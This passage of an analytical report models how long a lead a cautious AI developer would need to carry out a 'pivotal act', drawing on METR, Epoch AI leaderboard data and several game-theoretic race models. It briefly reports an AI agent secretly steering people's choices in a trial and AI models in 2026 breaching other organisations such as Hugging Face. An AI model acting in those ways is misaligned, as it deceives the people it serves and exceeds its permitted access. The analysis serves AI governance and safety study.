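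Outsiders also can't properly check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

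Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. In a 2025 METR trial, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed that AI had shortened the work by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how today's models affect speed, but it does show that users' impressions are no substitute for measuring the time.

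Other observers think the twofold estimate confirms a trend that was already visible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successors.) METR found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

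The evidence for a considerable speed-up at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for any exact number. However, METR studied only Anthropic, and the careful project's most dangerous rival may be another company.

### What a faster rival does to the tax

Suppose AI makes the rival's research 20% faster and the careful project gets no such help. The rival's 36-month path now takes 30 months, while the careful project still needs 54. The ratio of their times rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, so the tax rises from 50% to 80%. If f is 1, the required head start grows from 18 months to 24, plus the time the act takes.

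A 20% speed-up is small compared with METR's estimate, but a careful project would rarely avoid AI entirely. The table compares other cases, all with f = 1 and safety work that would take 18 months at human speed.

| Who works faster | Rival's time, in months | Careful project's time, in months | Extra time, τ | Head start needed, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36 | 54 | 50% | 18 + d |
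| Only the rival, by 20% | 30 | 54 | 80% | 24 + d |
| Only the rival, twice as fast | 18 | 54 | 200% | 36 + d |
| Both, twice as fast, but safety work stays at human speed | 18 | 36 | 100% | 18 + d |
| Both, twice as fast at everything | 18 | 27 | 50% | 9 + d |

When both developers use AI for everything except safety work, the percentage τ doubles but the required head start stays at 18 months, so a rise in τ can exaggerate how much the careful project's position has worsened. The project falls further behind if it forgoes AI help that its rival has, and gains ground if AI also speeds up its safety work.

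Which row applies depends partly on how the developer limits its system. A model trained only on proteins cannot write the code for its successor. Its developer could use other companies' general models, but METR attributes Anthropic's acceleration to models that Anthropic has not released. A developer that trains a general model and restricts only what customers can do with it keeps all of this help. An intermediate option is to withhold the ability to do AI research, which some would consider the most dangerous ability. A developer that chooses this option deliberately accepts the slower rows of the table. It also loses help with safety work, which Yudkowsky told Ngo would require an AI that can write AI code.

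The careful project can't easily reach the last row either, because human checks become the slowest step as AI speeds up the rest. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without that wait, a session could finish in a fifth of the time. Research overall would speed up less, since one person can keep many sessions going at once, but the time saved would still give a company in a hurry a reason to remove people from the process. As AI gets faster, each check the careful project keeps slows it more relative to its rival.

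Keeping the checks in name only would save time but might give little protection. In 86% of cases in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. A reviewer who wants to catch bad advice has to work through the problem independently, at human speed. The careful project could let AI do the safety work that a computer can verify and leave people the decisions that a computer can't verify, such as whether to train the next model. That would put the project between the last two rows, so it would still need a head start of 9 to 18 months, plus the time the act itself takes.

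## Comparing the lead needed with the lead available

The lead that the careful project needs depends mostly on quantities nobody can measure. The lead it has is easier to check, because researchers have scored the leading companies' models on the same tests for several years.

### How long leading models stay ahead

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests of AI ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

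The race is between developers, but those figures track individual models. They include a change of leader in December 2024, when o1 replaced o1-mini, even though both are OpenAI models. Sorting Epoch's scores by company puts OpenAI in first place for six months from September 2024, for seven months from April 2025, and again from December 2025 until at least June 2026.

A company can stay first for a long time with a short lead if it keeps releasing a better model just before its rivals match the last one. The relevant lead for the careful project is the time the next developer takes to reach the same level. Epoch's scores and release dates give the following leads.

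| Leading model | Score | Release date | First model from another developer to score as high | Lead, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | December 17, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 | November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.7 | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
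| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.9 | March 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

The longest of these leads is about three and a half months. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored within a third of a point of that in June. The difference is too small to be meaningful, since each score's confidence interval is more than 11 points wide. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

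The top score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, a two-point gap is roughly equivalent to less than two months of progress. In June 2026 Google's highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about six points, or roughly five months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Followers further back

A careful developer also has to worry about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once such a model is dangerous, an agreement among the leading companies no longer protects people, because anyone with enough chips can run the model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Epoch's previous analysis, from October 2025, found a lag of three months.

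Four months may understate the lag. Edwards and Emberson also report an average gap of eight points, which would take the leading models more than six months to cover at their usual pace. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. For cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at 4 to 7 months.

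Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The lead available therefore depends heavily on which rivals the careful project has to beat. An American company would have about seven months if it needed to beat only Chinese developers, but three months at most if it also had to beat its closest American competitor.

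### Leads that the scores miss

Epoch dates each model from its release, but a company can use a model internally long before that. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. Epoch's data also list an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score. A developer's real lead could therefore be much longer than its public one without outsiders knowing.

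A company's true lead is longer than its public releases suggest only if it holds its models back for longer than its rivals do. If every company waits six months before releasing its best model, the public lead matches the true lead. For a company with a public lead of three months to have a true lead of a year, it would have to wait nine months longer than its closest competitor. A careful company might well do so, since it would spend longer on testing. It would then seem less advanced than it was, and could even be ahead without appearing to be.

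A project's lead also includes its secret research methods, which no test of finished models can measure. In the introduction to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, for example, MIRI's lead of more than a year includes ideas that the project has developed but not published.

The index also averages over many abilities, while the act needs particular ones. A company might be level with its rivals overall but several months ahead at repairing software. That lead would help if the act consisted of repairing software, but it would not delay the day a rival's general model becomes dangerous.

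### The year that Yudkowsky asked for

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), written in November 2017, lists six things a project would need to have a real chance of building AGI safely. One is enough computing power, skilled labour and unpublished insight to produce a lead of at least a year over less cautious projects. The other five are trustworthy command, the ability to keep research secret, protection against spies, commitment to the common good, and a deep understanding of how hard alignment is.

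In his summary, the minimum lead is a year. When he grades projects on their resources, he calls them "adequate" only if they are two years ahead of everyone else and competitors could not obviously catch up by concentrating on the same goal. He gives a lower grade, "improving", to projects that can be a year ahead of most of the field when they focus on something unusual.

The year comes from Yudkowsky's view that, near the end, the project would most likely have to spend at least that long with a system powerful enough to destroy the world but not yet safe to trust with even the smallest useful act. Throughout that year, anyone who had the code could cause the catastrophe by removing the safeguards and running the system at full power, so a leak would end the race at once. He also guessed that a rival who learned only the key ideas could build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour.

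In this scenario the careful project reaches dangerous capability before it acts, so limiting its AI's capability doesn't reduce the lead it needs. It needs 12 months for the alignment work and then d months for the act. If the act takes three months, the project needs a lead of 15 months.

Since 2023, only GPT-4 has had a public lead close to a year. In 2017, Yudkowsky considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for a two-year lead. He believed that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had been trying to build that lead until Elon Musk made openness fashionable and started an arms race. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch's index for 23 days.

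Yudkowsky meant a lead over *less cautious* projects, so a close competitor with equally good safety practices would not reduce that lead. This makes the requirement easier to meet in principle, but Rob Bensinger wrote in a 2022 comment that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions. A company could rely on a competitor's caution only if it had good evidence that the competitor would stay cautious under pressure.

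### Working out the lead needed

The test from the start of the report gives the lead that a project needs as

L ≥ [(1+τ)f − 1]T + d

The 36 months used so far for T were only an illustration. The AI Futures Project gives a more recent figure of 18 months in *How to pace the US frontier*, its August 2026 proposals for regulation. This is the time between an AI that fully automates coding and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all thinking tasks. The project's forecasters chose the number "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about it.

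To use it here, suppose that a rival's system becomes dangerous at the second milestone. The race then starts when the careful project has an AI that automates coding, and the rival gets one L months later. Suppose also that safety work and capability limits add Yudkowsky's 50% to the careful project's time, and that the act takes three months, which is a guess for a fast act.

#### When progress speeds up

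If the act becomes possible after two thirds of the rival's time, the lower target exactly cancels the extra safety work:

L ≥ (1.5 × 2/3 − 1) × 18 + 3 = 3 months

Of the leads in the table above, only OpenAI's with o1 and GPT-5 were that long, and each exceeded the required length by less than two weeks. But if progress accelerates, the act may not be possible until well after two thirds of the time has passed.

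Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models such an acceleration. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale F that runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. Its rate of increase is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the developer's computing power and x is the share of it used to make models more capable. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. φ(F) represents the help researchers get from their own models. Gan assumes that K doubles every six months and that, for the same computing power, this help makes research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning.

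With these assumptions a developer at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and only three to cover the second. An act that needs half the capability range therefore has an f of 15/18, and the lead needed rises to

L ≥ (1.5 × 15/18 − 1) × 18 + 3 = 7.5 months

By the same equation, if f were two thirds, the developer would have covered only 29% of the range after 12 of the 18 months, so the act would have to be possible with an AI not much more capable than the one that automated coding. Of the acts compared earlier, producing evidence for governments and making modest repairs to software could meet that condition, but both would probably take far longer than three months.

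#### When only the rival uses AI fully

Now suppose the rival's 18 months depend on AI help that makes its research 20% faster, and the careful project does without this help. The careful project then needs 18 months to reach the halfway point at the rival's level of caution, 27 months with the safety work, and 30 months once the act is included. The rival finishes in 18 months, so the lead needed is 12 months. If the 20% speedup instead came on top of the help already assumed, the rival would finish in 15 months and the careful project in 25.5, so the lead needed would be 10.5 months.

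A project that gave up more AI help would fall much further behind. In Gan's model, a developer that never let its researchers use anything better than the first coding AI would need about 21 months to reach the halfway point, compared with 15. With Yudkowsky's 50% figure and the three-month act, this developer would need a lead of about 16 months.

#### When the 50% already includes the lower target

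Yudkowsky's wording is unclear about whether his 50% is an estimate of the whole product (1+τ)f. If it is, the product is 1.5, and the project needs a lead of 12 months, with 9 for the extra work and 3 for the act. It would need the same lead if the act required the full dangerous capability.

The table gives the lead needed in each case, and shows how it changes if the rival's path takes half or twice as long.

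| Assumption | (1+τ)f | Lead if T is 9 months | Lead if T is 18 months | Lead if T is 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act is possible after two thirds of the rival's time | 1.00 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The act is possible after five sixths of it | 1.25 | 5.25 | 7.5 | 12 |
| The same, and only the rival has AI that makes research 20% faster | 1.50 | 7.5 | 12 | 21 |
| The 50% already includes the lower target | 1.50 | 7.5 | 12 | 21 |
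| The act needs full dangerous capability | 1.50 | 7.5 | 12 | 21 |

Forecasts of T span a wide range. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts have medians between 9 and 18 months, but with a one-in-ten chance of T exceeding 3.6 years in one forecast and 15.5 years in another. A longer T gives everyone more time to prepare, but if safety work always adds the same percentage to T, it also puts the careful project more months behind.

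### What a short lead could buy

A developer can also start from its present lead and work out how much safety work that lead allows. For the act that needs half the capability range, with T at 18 months and d at three months, a three-month lead allows a τ of 20%, which is three months of safety work. A seven-week lead allows about 11%. If the act needs full dangerous capability, a three-month lead is only long enough for the act and leaves no time for extra safety work.

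The developer could take 47% longer over the half-range act and still beat a rival seven months behind, the average gap between Chinese and American models. That is almost all of the extra time Yudkowsky estimates. The careful project therefore nearly has the lead it needs if no American competitor is a threat, but falls far short if one is.

The developer's position looks slightly better in Gan's model because its computing power keeps growing while it works on safety, so it does its other research faster afterwards. For the half-range act, Yudkowsky's 50% comes to 7.5 months. If the developer did all the safety work first, it would reach the halfway point after about 19 months instead of 22.5, and would need a lead of less than four months. This calculation treats the 50% as a fixed number of months of extra work, but Yudkowsky was estimating the total delay, and his estimate may already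 account for better computers.

The saving also depends on doing the safety work early, when it is likely to achieve least because the developer would be studying a system much weaker than the one it meant to use. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth most late in the process, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and better AIs can help with alignment. But safety work done after the system reaches the required capability adds its full length to the schedule.

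All these calculations assume that the careful project is in the lead. Epoch's index ranks by scores on tests of ability, and it offers no evidence that the most careful developer will usually be first. A developer two months behind has an L of −2, which is five months short of the lead needed in even the easiest case in the table.

### How long a leader could stop

A developer's lead is how far ahead it is while both sides are making progress. If the developer finds a serious fault and has to stop, it needs to know the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ because the follower learns from the leader as well as from its own research.

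Gan's model separates the two sources of progress. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower advances at

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader, for example through published work. These ideas close a fixed share δ of the gap each month. In Gan's baseline, δ is 10.6%, and the ideas account for 81% of the follower's progress at first.

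When the leader stops, it produces no new ideas to borrow. The follower quickly absorbs the easy ones, but as the gap closes there is less left to learn. It has to cover the last part mostly through its own research, which is slow. If that research moves at a constant speed a, and the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

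#### Where the 12 months come from

The 12 months are an input to Gan's model, so they are not evidence that a leader would have that long. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much the follower must be borrowing for both to be true. The result was 81%, a share that nobody has measured. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the same catch-up time would imply a share of 58% with an eight-month lag and 94% with a four-month lag.

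These assumptions also make the baseline follower very weak on its own, unlike the largest AI companies. At the same capability and date, its own research moves at about 13% of the leader's full speed, the speed a developer could reach with 1.7% of the leader's computing power.

Gan therefore also calculates what happens when a follower six months behind borrows less and does more research itself:

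| Share of the follower's initial progress from borrowed ideas | Its own research speed compared with the leader's | Catch-up time, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None, with computing power equal to the leader's | 1.00 | 4.4 |

A follower with computing power equal to the leader's needs less than six months to make the same progress, because better and more numerous chips give it more computing power than the leader had at the time.

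#### A leader with a close rival

When the follower borrows nothing, Gan gives a formula for the catch-up time that uses only the lag L and the follower's research capacity κ, measured as a fraction of the leader's. At the moment when the leader stops, it is

T* = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/κ]

where γ is the rate at which research capacity grows. Gan's assumptions make this capacity double every year. For an equally equipped rival three months behind, the formula gives about 2.6 months. For one seven weeks behind, it gives a little over six weeks. A leader in either position could stop to fix a small fault, but if the fault required a redesign like the ones on Soares's list, which take many months, it would lose first place before it could start again.

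The time available also shrinks the later the rival starts to catch up, even if both sides have paused development until then, because both keep installing chips. In the baseline, it falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year pause and to 5.7 after a two-year pause. A developer that measures the rival's catch-up time at the start of a long pause cannot rely on that figure at the end.

#### What borrowing does to the test

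The test assumes that the rival reaches dangerous capability T months after it starts, whatever the careful project does. That is reasonable for a competitor with its own ideas and plenty of chips, but too pessimistic for a follower that depends on borrowing the leader's work, because such a follower slows down when the leader slows down or keeps its work secret.

In the baseline, Gan's follower would need about 49 months to reach the second milestone if it could borrow nothing. A careful project that took 50% longer than the full 18 months, and then took three months to act, would finish in 30 months and could beat such a rival without a head start. But it would have to keep practically everything secret for two and a half years, including from people who use its released models to learn how they work.

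So secrecy can help more than a long lead against a follower that mainly copies, but it helps much less against one that can repeat the research. A developer would need to know which kind of follower is closest behind it before relying on Gan's 12 months. The companies at the top of Epoch's index regularly pass one another within weeks, so for them the figures for a follower with equal computing power are the safer guide.

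## Predicting how rivals respond when one developer holds back

The calculations so far have mostly kept the rival on a fixed schedule, whatever the careful project does. But a rival can choose to change its speed. If one developer slows down, its competitors may try to overtake it, or they may slow down too because they have one less company to beat. Researchers have modelled this choice mathematically, and several AI companies paused some of their work in 2026.

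### How a close race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a number µ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning.
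4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

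Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both teams know this, and e is 1. The stronger team leads by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, the weaker team could beat it by going just below 0.3. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the follower. To overtake a leader with safety s and lead Δ, the follower must drop to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. These are equal when

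s − Δ = s(1 − e), or s = Δ/e

The leader in the example chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If it led by 0.6, the risk would be 40%. Halving the enmity would have the same effect as doubling the lead.

Teams choose different safety levels, s, when they know less. In the second version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But each of n equal teams already wins 1/n of the time, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). In the third version, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). In all three versions, s is capped at total safety.

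The table gives the average risk of disaster from their formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity, e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% for two teams to 4.0% for five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. In this model, ignorance about capability is never more dangerous than knowledge of it. Today's companies are closer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities, since anyone can compare their released models.

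Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that commits to total safety whatever the others do, but the outcome follows from their scoring rule. Suppose the team at 0.8 makes this commitment and the team at 0.5 believes it. The weaker team can now win with any safety level below 0.7, so the careful team loses the race, but the risk falls from 70% to 30%. The weaker team would let the careful team win only if its enmity were less than 0.3, the size of that team's lead.

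A third team at 0.4 would reverse the effect on safety. With the careful team out of contention, the other two are only 0.1 apart, so the winner's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Restraint by one developer can therefore increase the risk if it leaves two close rivals. This case seems realistic, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly been within a few months of one another on Epoch's scores.

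### Three companies that share the danger

In that model only the winner is dangerous, and teams choose how careful to be. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead has three companies choose how fast to go, and any of them can cause a catastrophe that ruins all three. The model uses the same accelerating 18-month path as Gan's work on catch-up time. Its other main inputs are:

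- At full speed, the path carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example.
- Each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety and chooses a share for making models more capable. The rest serves customers.
- Each company accounts for a third of the total danger.
- Half of the industry's final value is a prize for commercial leadership. A head start of one year multiplies a company's odds of winning it, against any one rival, by 2.5.

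Delay makes the path safer because it gives safety knowledge time to build up. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Gan adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe into a total hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386.

If the three companies decided together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered H by at least 0.0025, which is what they lose by receiving their profits a month later. A company that decides alone counts only its own third of the danger and also worries about losing the prize. It accepts the month only if H falls by at least

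Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of the industry's value. That is 33 times as much. The companies therefore spend half of their computing power on making models more capable. Under a common rule, which would bind all three to the research share that is best for them jointly, they would spend only 0.06%. The path would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

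The table compares restraint by one company with a rule that imposes the same research share on everyone. The rivals' finishing times come from the model's formula for arrival dates.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals finish after, in months | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three adopt the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 75% |
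| 10% | 46% | 18.5 | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 | 57% | 6% |

When one company almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs by nearly a third but finish only two months later. Moderate cuts cause little delay because the companies' computing power keeps growing, and research slows by a smaller percentage than its share of that power is cut.

The restrained company's own danger nearly disappears, and this accounts for 14 of the 18 percentage points by which risk falls. The rivals' response accounts for the rest. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, H would have been two thirds of 1.386 plus a third of 0.060, or 0.944, which is a risk of 61%. The 14-point reduction depends on dividing the danger equally between the companies. If one reckless developer is enough for a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky believes, removing a careful company from the race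 helps much less.

The rivals slow down because they have one less serious competitor for the prize. Milder restraint could instead make them speed up. Gan finds that when one of N companies slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With three companies the threshold is three times, which is exactly the baseline value. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect rivals to follow a company that slows down slightly.

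Reducing the number of companies works better. With two companies, Gan finds that each would spend 11% of its computing power on capability research and the risk would be 53%. With four, research rises to 95%, the maximum, and risk to 81%. These figures assume that a fixed total danger is divided among the companies. If each new company adds danger of its own, the share spent on research may fall as the number grows, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five companies. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number.

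Rivals can also respond by racing faster when a careful project shares its safety methods. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would then race at 61% of computing power instead of 50%, which would cancel a quarter of that improvement and leave the risk at 66%.

The contrast is less extreme when the estimated danger is lower. If the risk under full speed is 25%, a common rule would still cut it to 3.8%, with each company spending 0.72% of its computing power on capability research. A company deciding alone would then require about seven times the safety benefit that the common rule requires. Gan doesn't report what one company's restraint would achieve in this case. If its rivals did not respond at all, the risk would be about 18.5%, by the same arithmetic as before.

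These numbers describe a scenario, since Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% on capability research. No strength produces that result if the full-speed path takes less than about 13 months or if its risk is below about 12%. The main model fixes safety spending and the growth rate of computing power, and it leaves out income from customers along the way. Each company must also pick one research share and keep it throughout. A real rival could wait to see whether its competitor had actually slowed down, and change its plans as it learned more.

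### When a slower pace can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any moment. The safety level, meaning the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. Nothing bad happens while both firms stay at or below the safety level. If the more advanced firm goes above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

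A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Racing means going at speed 1, and pacing means keeping exactly to the safety level, at speed g. What the firms do depends on λ, the "effective hazard", a single measure of how dangerous racing is:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and the firms cannot keep to the safe pace.
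- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing is stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and universal racing is not.

One of their examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. Two firms that both start at the safety level and keep pace with it each receive a payoff of 0.400, compared with 0.345 if they race. A leader that stays at the safety level while its rival races, then races too once the rival catches up, gets 0.340. Both firms therefore do 16% better by holding back together than by racing. But a firm that holds back alone does about 1.5% worse than if both had raced, so each firm will race if it expects the other to.

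This middle case fits an objection that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes to the usual argument for speed. That argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* replies that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in a developer's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports that reply only if the danger is high enough, and it assumes both firms know the level of danger. A real company that thinks a disaster unlikely has no reason to slow down just because its competitor is worried.

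Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a delay L, when the rival releases its system. A firm can then race in secret for a time L and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if L is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safety level, the limit on L is about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. The paper suggests that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay by reporting progress before release.

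Information thus makes the race safer in this model but more dangerous in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose only once and can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting safety to match. Firms that can change course later can use the same news to check that a rival is still holding back, and they can threaten to race if it stops.

This creates a conflict for the plan MIRI described, because secrecy keeps rivals from copying a careful project but also keeps them from seeing that it has slowed down. They may assume it is racing and do the same. The project could try to reveal how capable its AI is without revealing its methods, but rivals would learn from even a trusted measurement how far they were from overtaking it.

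### How people played an AI race

All of these models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. Pairs of participants played a race of at least five rounds. After the fifth, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

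The experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict their choices. The researchers then ran an exploratory analysis of the data from 338 participants, and the clearest pattern was that people reacted to their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had done so.

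The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates add up to a small effect in the opposite direction.

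If companies behaved the same way, a careful developer could hope that its visible restraint would make rivals somewhat more careful, and it should worry more about a rival that had fallen behind. But players in the experiment risked only their own winnings, and no choice could harm everyone. The experiment also cannot show how directors answer to investors, or react when a competitor claims to have slowed down and they cannot check the claim.

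### What changes if the developer means to act

In the race models, the restrained developer cannot end the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the first full AI counts, so a team that aims for less gains nothing. In the other two, a developer that slows down is still exposed to whatever its rivals do. If the restrained developer can carry out an act that ends the race, restraint could achieve far more than the 57% in Gan's table suggests.

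However, the project can't expect much help from rivals before its AI can perform the act. It has to continue research until then, so the rows with mild restraint describe it better than the row in which one company nearly stops. At a research share of 10%, the rivals finish only half a month later, while the project's own research would be much slower. The project could gain the same half month by being ready sooner.

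Rivals may also learn what the project intends. A company that expects to be shut down loses its prize unless it finishes first, so this expectation raises what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Critch predicted that fear of a pivotal act would make rivals race harder. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much sooner they might finish. If the contest becomes twice as decisive, the companies spend the maximum on capability research and finish in 14.6 months instead of 18.

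A project that kept to its own schedule would then need 3.4 more months of lead, which raises the requirement from 7.5 months to about 11 for the act that needs half the range of capability. Doubling is an arbitrary choice, but this loss is larger than the two months gained when one company almost stops, so a careful project can lose more by alarming its rivals than it can gain from their restraint.

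### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities in its models. The new version dropped a promise to pause development when the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

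The new rule resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can take more safety precautions when further ahead. With leads of weeks or a few months, Anthropic might seldom have to pause. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back for as long as their rivals do, but if two companies with no lead over each other both adopted a rule based on the size of the lead, both would carry on.

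Companies still paused some work that year, after their AI systems had broken into other organisations. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks after its models breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to a Bulgarian news report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, the company also said it was ready to slow down again if it could not ensure enough control. OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra in September. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

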